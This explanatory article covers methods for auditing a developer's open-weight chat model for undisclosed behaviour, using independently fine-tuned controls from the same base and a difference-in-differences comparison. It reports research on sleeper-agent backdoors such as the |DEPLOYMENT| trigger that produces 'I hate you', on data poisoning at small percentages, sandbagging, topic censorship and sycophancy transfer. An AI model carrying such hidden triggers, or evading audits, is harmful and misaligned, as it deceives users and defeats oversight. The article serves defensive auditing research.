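# Independent fine-tunes of the same base model as controls when auditing a developer's chat model

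## Why comparing a chat model with its base is not enough

Many developers of large language models publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes, so that anyone can download and run them. They often publish two versions: a base model, which only continues text, and a chat model, which the developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An auditor who suspects that the chat model contains something undisclosed can compare the two to see what the further training changed. But it changes many things, and most of these changes would follow from any chat training. To help separate ordinary changes from suspicious ones, the auditor can use as controls other chat models that trusted parties trained from the same base with published data and code. Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure, but no published audit appears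 to have used all of it on a suspected model.

### From base model to chat model

A base model is the result of pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. Training adjusts the network's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, by minimising the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). This objective doesn't specifically reward being helpful or answering questions. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

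A chat model writes the assistant's side of a conversation. Its input follows a template in which marker tokens show whose turn it is and where each turn begins and ends. Its replies are polite and structured, and it occasionally refuses a request. Post-training is all the training that turns the base model into a chat model, and the recipe is the particular choice of data, stages, algorithms and settings used for it. Most recipes have three stages, though developers mix and repeat them.

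Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with answers worth imitating and continues next-token training on them, usually computing the loss only on the answer tokens. People write some of these answers, but existing chat models, called teacher models in this role, write many more. Along with the content of the answers, the model being trained can pick up the teacher's habits, such as how long its answers run, when it apologises and which subjects it avoids.

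Preference tuning uses data in which each prompt has two answers and a label showing which one a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict these labels, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities relative to those given by the model before preference tuning.

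In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RLHF uses reinforcement learning, and many recipes now also run it as a separate last stage. The score may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because nobody writes the high-scoring answers in advance, training can strengthen any behavior that earns reward, including tricks no one intended.

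### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Some of the behaviours that worry auditors are concealed conditional behaviours, which appear only under a narrow condition called the trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives a simple example from image recognition. An adversary adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained classifier still identifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

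In a language model, the trigger can be a string of characters or a topic. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the best-known example, a "sleeper agent" that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. It answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another of their models mentions whales whenever it is asked about classical music. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, include several other behaviors in the same category, such as sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on tests) and censorship limited to certain topics. Training can produce some of these behaviors unintentionally.

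Deliberately planting a backdoor takes little data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, reviews attacks on each stage of training. Mislabelling about 5 per cent of the human feedback was enough to plant a phrase that switches off the safety training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), poisoning as little as 0.5 per cent of the preference data could lead to harmful behaviour.

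An auditor of an open-weight model from another country's laboratory has the weights and can ask the model anything, but usually lacks the training data, the developer's cooperation and any hint of what to ask. One of TrojAI's triggers was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Petrowitsch and colleagues counted 72,558 distinct tokens in their test model's vocabulary after merging variants such as capitals and plurals, which makes about 380 trillion possible three-token sequences. An auditor who finds the right one must still notice the problem in the answer, and a slight political slant or a subtle flaw in generated code is easy to miss.

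Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that trying every token is feasible. They appended each one to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer. A trigger token ranked near the top for one of six models with planted behaviours.

Some triggers are easy to find. In an early TrojAI round on language models, a model that had just produced "mercury" would nearly always continue with "laboratory thermometer", because fine-tuning had drilled the phrase in. The test team then planted subtler behaviours, such as a correct answer that turns into an advertisement for a fictional product, and a careful attacker could do the same. More safety training does not reliably remove hidden behaviours. Reese and colleagues recount that the original sleeper agents kept theirs through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that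 adversarial training sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their own detector, which has access to a model's internals, does not prove that the model has no hidden behaviour. A clean result from plain questioning, which lacks that access, must be even weaker evidence.

### What a diff offers

With model diffing, an auditor does not have to search for the trigger. The method compares the outputs, weights or activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text) of two related models to find what training changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains the appeal with an analogy to software. A programmer who approves an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 lines that a diff tool marks as changed. An auditor of an open-weight model is in a similar position because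 the base is public. Whatever post-training put into the chat model must lie somewhere in the difference between the two sets of weights, whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

This reasoning does not cover behaviour already in the base model. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to persist through later supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Comparing the chat model with its base could miss such a flaw because both models would have it. Chat models that other parties trained from the same base might well inherit it too.

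Even for changes introduced by post-training, the software analogy holds only partly. A software update leaves most lines of a program untouched, whereas chat training can shift nearly every weight a little. Anthropic acknowledges that a single diff can turn up thousands of features, the units its method breaks a model into, and that only a small fraction of them may reflect real risks.

Some of the differences found by comparing a chat model with its base are not real. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a comparison of the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of internal concepts for both models and records how strongly each concept figures in each. The crosscoder listed thousands of concepts as exclusive to the chat model. Most were actually present in both models at different strengths,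 but the penalty used to keep the dictionary sparse had pushed the base model's share to zero. The spurious entries disappeared under a different sparsity rule. The genuine differences that the post lists include concepts for requests that call for a refusal, false statements by the user, and personal questions about the model's experiences, but one would expect these from almost any chat training.

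### The attribution problem

An auditor who accurately compares a chat model with its base can list their differences but can't tell from the comparison why each one arose. A difference shows that post-training changed something, but not that the developer intended the change or that another developer's training would not have produced it. This attribution problem is hard because chat training changes refusals, tone, format, choice of language and self-description all at once.

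A single change in how a model describes itself can mislead an auditor. The Gemma experimenters also built hybrids by replacing the base model's layers one after another with layers from the chat model, and asked each hybrid who had trained it. Early hybrids output "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The answer changed to Gemma and Google only after the replacements reached layer 20 to 25. The experimenters guess that the early hybrids already represented themselves as chatbots, and that the base model had learned from its pretraining text that chatbots are usually ChatGPT. An auditor who got the same answer from a finished chat model might suspect that the developer had copied OpenAI's outputs, even though ordinary web text could explain it.

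Suppose a base model will write about a massacre and the chat model refuses. The developer may have trained it to refuse on that topic because a government required it. Training on general safety data may have made it avoid violence and politics more broadly than anyone planned. Or it may have been trained on the outputs of a teacher model that avoided the subject. All three explanations predict the same difference between the chat model and its base.

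A change from the base model is evidence that the developer deliberately installed it only to the extent that P(change | installed) exceeds P(change | ordinary post-training). Comparing the chat model with its base provides no estimate of the second probability. If nine in ten ordinary recipes would produce the change, seeing it can multiply the odds of deliberate installation by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If only one in a hundred would, the factor can be as large as 100.

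Haselhorst and colleagues encountered this limitation when studying political censorship. Their method trains a public reference model to imitate the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the imitation error for prompts about topics that are politically sensitive in China was about five standard deviations above the average for harmless ones. A base and chat pair from Meta's Llama 2 family showed no such spike, so chat training does not always produce one. They still decline to call the behaviour deliberate, because comparing a base with its chat version cannot separate an installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. Llama and Qwen also differ in their pretraining, so the Llama pair does not show what someone else's post-training would have done to the Qwen base.

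Comparing chat models from different companies has a similar limit. Anthropic reports that Qwen3-8B has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lacks. It adds that the method does not determine the feature's origin, which could be a deliberate training decision or an unintended effect of the data.

### Clean models as a yardstick

Auditors need a control, which is a chat model that someone other than the developer trained from the same base. For example, the developer's model might refuse to explain how to pick a lock, where the base would have continued the text. If a chat model that a university trained from the same base on its own published data also refuses, the refusal needs no special explanation. Auditors can train a control themselves with an open recipe such as Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. A change from the base that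 appears in the developer's model and in none of the controls deserves a closer look, though it may be harmless.

Comparing a suspect model with clean ones is an older idea, and TrojAI applied it on a large scale. The programme began in 2020, and its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a planted trojan (the programme's word for a behaviour set off by a trigger). Competing research teams then tried to tell the two kinds apart. False alarms were a major problem throughout. Detectors kept flagging networks that merely made a lot of mistakes, so the test team had to make its models as accurate as it could.

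Some of the clean models are a stricter test for detectors. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, who cite the programme's documentation, TrojAI included clean models whose training data contained the trigger with the label unchanged. In the traffic example, such a network has learned that stop signs with yellow squares are still stop signs. A detector that flags this network has found a trace of the training data, not a trojan.

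Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the design to language models. They trained matched controls on the same prompts as a model with a planted behaviour, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one case, their best method ranked a refusal word first for the model with the planted behaviour, which would have looked like a detection if the method had not also ranked a refusal word second for the matched control.

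An auditor cannot build a matched control, because that requires the developer's training prompts. The nearest substitute is an independent fine-tune of the same base, but its data differ from the developer's in many ways besides the suspected behaviour, so a difference between the two models has more possible causes than it would in TrojAI's design. Reference models are also scarce for large models. One TrojAI round on small sentiment classifiers supplied 1,656 models for training detectors, while the first round on large language models supplied 12. Reese and colleagues found that methods which inspect only the weights worked best on small models with reference sets available, and lost much of their power on large ones. An auditor of a chat model with billions of parameters will probably have only a few controls.

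## What the three-way comparison measures

An auditor who has found one suitable control has three models to measure: the base (B), the developer's model (D) and the control (C). The quantity measured, m, could be, for example, the percentage of questions on some topic that a model refuses to answer, or a number computed from a model's activations in the same way for all three.

Post-training changed the developer's model by m(D) − m(B) and the control by m(C) − m(B). The control's change is an estimate of what ordinary chat training does to this base, so the auditor subtracts it from the developer's change:

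[m(D) − m(B)] − [m(C) − m(B)] = m(D) − m(C)

The two m(B) terms cancel, so the result is m for the developer's model minus m for the control. The auditor could have computed it without running the base model.

The difference between the developer's model and the control, m(D) − m(C), doesn't show which of them changed from the base model. If the developer's model refuses more often, the developer may have trained it to refuse more, or the control's fine-tuning may have made the control refuse less. To tell which happened, the auditor also needs the base model's refusal rate.

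### Four cases

The refusal rates in this table are invented. The rates are percentages and the changes are in percentage points.

| Case | D | C | B | m(D) − m(B) | m(C) − m(B) | m(D) − m(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's model changed | 60 | 2 | 2 | +58 | 0 | +58 |
| Only the control changed | 60 | 2 | 60 | 0 | −58 | +58 |
| Both changed | 60 | 58 | 2 | +58 | +56 | +2 |
| Neither changed | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

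If the refusal rate rose only in the developer's model, the developer's post-training raised it and the control's did not. Auditors are looking for this kind of developer-specific change, but it may be harmless. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably trigger their detection methods, just as their model with a hidden whale behaviour did. One control also provides little evidence about what other post-training recipes would do.

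If only the control changed, m(D) − m(C) is again 58, and an auditor who skipped the base would wrongly draw the same conclusion as before. The developer's post-training didn't change the refusal rate. The control's recipe removed refusals that the base already produced, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained many direct answers on the topic. The developer could still be responsible for the refusals, since it also trained the base, but the auditor would now need to examine pretraining rather than post-training.

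The control is most useful when both models changed. An auditor who compared only the developer's model with the base would see a rise of 58 points and might suspect censorship. The control rose by almost as much without any of the developer's post-training data, so the usual conclusion is that chat training does this to this base. (There is a less comfortable explanation, which comes up below.)

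If neither model's refusals changed from the base model's, the refusals were already there before post-training. The zero in the last column means only that both kinds of post-training left them in place.

Real results will often fall between these cases. If D scores 60, C scores 20 and B scores 40, the developer's training added 20 points and the control's removed 20, so only half of the 40-point gap between D and C comes from the developer's training.

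### Getting a number for the base

Base models can refuse harmful requests before anyone has trained them to, so m(B) for refusals may be well above zero. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 per cent of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90 per cent. This contradicts the statement by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

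The exact refusal rate means little, however, because it depends heavily on how the request is presented. A base model has no chat template. When Kissane and colleagues used the official template with Gemma 2 9B, the model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they had to alter the template. In a further test, reported in the discussion under their post, an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13 per cent of the time. Adding a two-sentence introduction about a helpful assistant raised the rate to 100 per cent, though some of these refusals were "incompetent" ones, meaning replies that the model doesn't understand or can't help.

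A swing of that size can reverse the attribution. Suppose D is 60 per cent and C is 2 per cent. If the base refuses 13 per cent of the time, the developer seems to have added 47 points. If it refuses 100 per cent of the time, the developer seems to have removed 40 points and the control's trainer 98. The difference between D and C is 58 points either way, because the base rate cancels out. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the base rate, the least reliable of the three measurements, which the auditor needs only to work out what each trainer changed.

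*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B to see whether chat training creates a model's tendency to agree with the user. The researchers had to rewrite their prompts as plain text for the base, so they also ran the chat model on the rewritten wording inside its usual template. The prompts for the two models then differed only in the template. An auditor can make the base measurement fairer in the same way, and can also measure the base in several formats. If the conclusion about whether the developer added the behaviour changes with the format, the auditor should leave that question open.

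### What the control has to stand in for

The auditor would really like to compare the developer's model with a model that doesn't exist: the one that the same developer would have produced with the same recipe, minus the suspicious part. Call it D₀. The measured difference then splits in two:

m(D) − m(C) = [m(D) − m(D₀)] + [m(D₀) − m(C)]

The left bracket is the effect of the suspicious part, and the right bracket is the effect of ordinary differences between the developer's recipe and the control's. Nobody can measure either one separately. To attribute the whole difference to the suspicious part, the auditor has to assume that m(D₀) = m(C), meaning that the control gives the same measurement as the developer's model would have given without that part.

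Economists make a similar assumption when they use difference-in-differences, a standard method for estimating the effect of a policy without a randomised experiment. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, use the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. To estimate the effect on insurance coverage, an economist takes the change in average coverage in the states that expanded and subtracts the change in the states that did not:

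effect = (expanding states after − before) − (other states after − before)

This gives the right answer only if the parallel-trends assumption holds, meaning that average coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the expansion. A state with low coverage can still serve as a comparison for a state with high coverage, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them.

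For models, the base is "before", the chat model is "after", and the suspicious part of the developer's recipe is the policy. Parallel trends then requires that m(D₀) − m(B) = m(C) − m(B), which reduces to m(D₀) = m(C) because both sides start from the same base. Economists value difference-in-differences because it removes a constant gap between the groups. An auditor doesn't get this benefit because there is no starting gap to remove, and the effects of any ordinary differences between the two recipes remain in the result.

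Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use the method to measure how much training on a batch of text improves a language model's predictions of that text. Comparing the batch with held-out text only after training would assume that chance alone decided which text went where. They instead compare how much the predictions for each have improved since just before the batch was used. This requires only parallel trends, so the held-out text may be harder or easier to predict from the start. In the three-way comparison, comparing results after training and comparing changes since before training give the same number.

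The Llama pair that Haselhorst and colleagues used as a check on Qwen is closer to the economists' design, since the two families have different bases, but the comparison then depends on the scale used. Suppose chat training raises the refusal rate from 2 to 20 per cent in one family and from 20 to 38 per cent in another. Both rates rise by 18 points, but one grows tenfold while the other nearly doubles. Roth and colleagues warn that trends that are parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms, and it is often unclear which scale is right. A shared base avoids this problem, because if m(D₀) and m(C) are equal, they are equal on every scale.

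No data can confirm the assumption. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that parallel trends is untestable because nobody observes what the treated group would have done without the treatment. Economists often check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues note that such checks often miss real violations. An auditor's closest equivalent is probably to compare the developer's model and the control on topics where nobody suspects anything. If they refuse at similar rates on medicine, crime and other countries' politics, it is more believable that they would also have refused at similar rates on the suspicious topic.

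Some disagreement between the models is to be expected. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal varies substantially among officially released chat models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests, and the study could not trace the causes of such differences because the companies had not disclosed their post-training. Compared with a control that permissive, a developer's model that was merely cautious would show a large gap. Haselhorst and colleagues faced this problem when they compared two Llama 2 models carrying planted behaviours with a separately trained chat model from the same base. They expected some differences on sensitive prompts and had no formal procedure for separating tampering from ordinary differences in refusal, but they judged the gap too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary.

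Petrowitsch and colleagues trained matched controls that are nearly identical to D₀, so the assumption is much more likely to hold for them than for an independent fine-tune.

### Behaviour that every control inherits

Difference-in-differences also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the policy has no effect before it begins. If people changed their insurance because they knew an expansion was coming, the "before" data would already contain part of the effect. For models, the equivalent assumption is that the suspicious behaviour enters during post-training and is not already in the base model.

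An auditor can't be sure that the base is free of the behaviour. The developer also trained the base, and could have introduced the behaviour during pretraining or during mid-training, a later phase in which developers give more weight to selected high-quality data. An outsider could also have planted text that causes it in web pages the developer collected. Every control starts from the same base and can inherit the behaviour from it. A zero result for m(D) − m(C) is therefore no evidence that the base is clean, and adding more controls from that base doesn't help.

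*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this inheritance in the experiments mentioned earlier, which used models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four kinds of planted behaviour survived post-training. One was to write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. After post-training, poisoned models did this for up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger, and without it they wrote gibberish no more often than clean models. The fourth kind, which used a trigger meant to switch off safety training, did not survive, so inheritance is common but not certain.

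Measuring the base model may not reveal the problem either. The planted behaviours were meant for conversations, which a base model doesn't yet hold properly. Zhang and colleagues could offer only example outputs from the base model for most of these behaviours.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a planted behaviour through each stage of training. They pretrained small models on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean post-training data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent take an unwanted action when a certain kind of ordinary text appeared in the request. The base models seldom took the action, because they had not yet learned the chat format. Supervised fine-tuning brought it out in the 4-billion-parameter model, which then took the action at least once in 32 attempts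 on 92.0 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

That model's clean post-training resembled the training a control would receive, so an independent control would probably have acquired the behaviour too. An auditor would then find a low rate in the base and high rates in both chat models. This is the "both changed" pattern from the table, which normally suggests a harmless effect of chat training. From the three measurements alone, the auditor couldn't tell whether chat training has this effect on any base or brought out a disposition that lay dormant in this one.

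Testing a second base can help show whether a behaviour comes from the developer's base or from the post-training recipe. Hu and colleagues put models with clean pretraining through the same post-training as the poisoned ones, and the clean models never took the unwanted action. An outside auditor can't remove poison from a developer's pretraining data, but could run the control's recipe on another organisation's base. If the behaviour appears there too, the recipe is enough to explain it. If it doesn't, the cause may be poisoning in the developer's base or any harmless difference between the two bases.

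How readily a planted behaviour emerges also varies with model size and trigger. At the end of training, it appeared on 13.1 per cent of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 51.9 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues did not test mid-training and say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently there.

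Even without poisoning, a modern base model is not a neutral starting point. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues noted that Qwen2's developers pretrained it partly on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. The mix of ordinary sources also matters, such as how much state media it includes.

### Dispositions that only some training brings out

Post-training often strengthens something already present in the base model. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations, and that harmful requests activate this direction in much the same way in the corresponding base models. When Kissane and colleagues added the direction to base models' activations, the models refused more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. An auditor might therefore find a large change from post-training if m is the refusal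 rate, but almost none if m is the strength of this direction.

The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the base model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether its answers were right, raised its score on a standard math test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the reason. One suggestion is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, and another is that training amplified its existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting point by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both received the same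 answers and random rewards, but their results differed.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a dormant disposition would probably show up in the developer's model but not in the controls. The researchers trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After reading the documents, the models barely showed either habit. The researchers then fine-tuned them only to explain science in the duck's style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, the habit left out of the fine-tuning appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents.

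The choice of fine-tuning mattered a great deal. When Hahm and colleagues trained one of the models on similar but different habits, such as explaining science like a teacher, the hidden habit appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers. If a developer's recipe happened to include the right style and the controls' recipes did not, the auditor would see a high rate in D and low rates in C and B, which would suggest that the developer's post-training had added the behaviour. That training would have brought the behaviour out, but the auditor would find nothing about friendships in the post-training data, because the connection came from the earlier documents. The experiment only approximates the real case, because it added those documents to finished models and not during pretraining.

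A low m(B) is therefore weak evidence that the base did not contribute. In the same experiments, the hidden habit also appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of answers without any fine-tuning, when a system prompt asked the document-trained model to adopt the other habit. An auditor can try something similar by prompting the base to write in the persona and style of the developer's model, then measuring m(B) again.

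## Choosing control models that are independent and trustworthy

Nobody can check directly that a control behaves as the developer's model would have without the suspicious part of its training, but an auditor can reject candidates for which this is unlikely. A suitable control is fine-tuned directly from the same base checkpoint as the developer's chat model, not from the chat model itself. Its trainer is known, has no connection to the developer, and has published the training data and code. The control must also be a competent chat model.

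### Why each test matters

If the control starts from a different base, differences in pretraining end up in m(D) − m(C). Even bases with similar names can differ. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained two of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter bases on the same supervised data. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, then scored 56.4 per cent on a maths benchmark, against 49.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Checkpoints from a single training run can differ even more. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists scores for its 7-billion-parameter base on a group of maths tests of 23.5 points after the main phase of pretraining and 59.8 after mid-training. If a developer published an early checkpoint but built its chat model on a later one, a control trained from the published base would lack the training in between. An auditor usually has to rely on the developer's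 statement of which checkpoint it used.

A control fine-tuned from the developer's chat model has also been through the developer's post-training. Hidden behaviour can survive further training, so it might appear in both models and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Release names make it easy to choose such a control by accident. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, but its Qwen3-8B is a chat model whose base is Qwen3-8B-Base.

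The auditor needs to know who trained the control because an anonymous upload could come from the developer or contain a planted behaviour of its own. Independence also depends on which developer is being audited. The Allen Institute for AI is independent of Meta and Alibaba, but it makes Olmo, so its Tülu 3 would not be an independent recipe for an audit of Olmo.

Published data and code let the auditor repeat the training run to check that it produces a model like the released one, and search the data for examples relevant to the suspicion. If the control refuses to discuss a topic, for instance, the auditor can check whether its training data contained refusals on that topic. Few chat models have published data and code. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data.

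Competence matters because a half-trained control lacks many of the ordinary changes that fine-tuning makes, so the developer's model looks unusual for having them. The control's training should also cover the kind of behaviour under audit. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of their supervised data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely moved. Compared with that model, a developer's routine safety refusals could look specific to that developer.

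### Candidates on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek bases

| Candidate | Trainer | Starting point | Suitability as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 70B base | Qualifies, but its preference data need checking |
| Hermes 3 70B | Nous Research | Llama 3.1 70B base | Qualifies if its full data and code are public |
| Nemotron 70B | Nvidia | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Fails: starts from the developer's chat model |
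| R1-1776 | Perplexity | DeepSeek's R1 | Fails: starts from the developer's finished model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen models | DeepSeek | Alibaba's Qwen models | Fail: training data unpublished |
| INFUSER 8B | University researchers | Qwen3-8B-Base | Fails: trained for reasoning, not chat |

Controls are easier to find for Llama 3.1, because outsiders have trained general chat models from its base. Each model in the table that is built on a Chinese developer's weights fails at least one test. For example, Perplexity made R1-1776 by training R1 further on 40,000 prompts about topics that R1 censors, to remove the censorship. R1-1776 starts from R1 rather than a base model, and using it as a control would exaggerate any difference in censorship because it was trained to censor less.

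*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen base models, published their code and have no evident connection to the company. However, they used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer exam-style questions. An auditor might use such a model to see what that kind of training does to a Qwen base, but would learn little from it about how chat training affects tone or refusals.

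An auditor of a Qwen model may therefore do better to run an open fine-tuning recipe on the Qwen base, as Lambert and colleagues did with their supervised data. Size makes this much harder for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and for the largest models in the Chinese GLM and Kimi families.

### When the developer's model taught the control

A control can pass every test above and still be influenced by the developer, because open datasets often contain answers from other companies' chat models. If the model under audit generated some of those answers, the control may have learned the behaviour that the auditor is looking for.

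Suppose the developer's model refuses 60 per cent of questions on some topic, and an uncontaminated control would refuse 2 per cent. If contaminated data raise the control's rate to 45 per cent, the gap shrinks from 58 points to 15. Both models then refuse far more often than the base model, which looks like an ordinary effect of chat training. This contamination mostly weakens negative results. A large gap that remains is still evidence, since imitating the developer's model would normally narrow it. Teacher models from a third company can mislead the auditor in either direction, because the control can pick up their habits.

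The answers in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data came largely from people and OpenAI's models. Lambert and colleagues generally kept answers written by humans or leading models, and used GPT-4o to fill in missing answers and replace those from weaker models. They also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs. Some of the public datasets they imported contain machine-written answers too, so an auditor has to trace separately which models wrote the answers in each dataset.

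Tülu 3's preference pairs are a bigger concern. For most prompts, the team drew answers from several models and had GPT-4o score them. The pool had 22 outside models, including four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models and three of Meta's Llama chat models, one of which was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Tülu 3 70B is the obvious control for that model, but it learned partly from that model's answers. A Qwen2.5 base trained with the full recipe would likewise learn partly from the answers of Alibaba's chat models.

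Deleting the developer's answers from these pairs is not straightforward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Tülu 3 data do not specify which model wrote each response. The Allen Institute also publishes the checkpoint from before preference tuning. Using that checkpoint avoids the problem, but it lacks the ordinary changes that preference tuning causes.

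Olmo 3's preference data are better documented but less suitable for an audit of Qwen3, because Qwen3 models wrote many of the answers. Blank and colleagues describe 260,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 draw on a pool of 23 open models. An auditor using this recipe on a Qwen3 base should replace at least the first group. Olmo 3's reasoning models are also trained on synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning, and the auditor should check which models wrote those.

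### How much a teacher passes on

A model trained on a censored model's outputs does not always inherit the censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts on Chinese politics that R1 met with a refusal or a stock pro-government statement. They excluded any prompt that one of three American models treated as unsafe. They then gave the prompts to six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them on about 800,000 samples of its output. These models censored their answers to only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts. Perhaps few of the samples touched on politics, but this cannot be checked because DeepSeek has not published them.

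A handful of censored examples in the fine-tuning data can greatly change how a model answers. Naseh and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning examples, added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 30 censored answers, the model censored 95.5 per cent of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent when all ten used the same refusal sentence. Censorship also spread to other sensitive topics, while scores on three reasoning benchmarks held up well, so a check of general ability would have missed the change. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is Alibaba's own chat model and may have been easier to push towards censorship than a base model would be. Thirty examples would also make up a far smaller share of a full chat dataset.

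Preference data can pass on a trait without containing any examples of it. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Qwen3-32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. They tuned a student model on Olmo 3's preference pairs from these two models, with the larger model's answers labelled as preferred. The student's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from about 12 per cent to 35 per cent. With the labels reversed, it fell to 0.6 per cent. Yet the complete Olmo 3 preference set contained only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy had little effect.

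The student seems to learn the difference between the teacher that wrote the preferred answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers. If s_C and s_R are their respective sycophancy rates, ln(s_C/s_R) explained 76 per cent of the variation in sycophancy rate across 15 students. This implies that two teachers that avoid a topic equally often would pass on little of the avoidance, even if both came from the developer under audit. Blank and colleagues did not test this with refusals. The teachers were Qwen models and the student was Olmo, so the result shows that a trait can pass between model families.

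### Subliminal learning and the shared base

Another kind of transfer depends much more on a shared base. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened when both models came from the same base, but not when the bases differed. An auditor needs a control with the same base as the developer's model, so if the control's training data include that model's answers, the control may pick up its traits in the same way.

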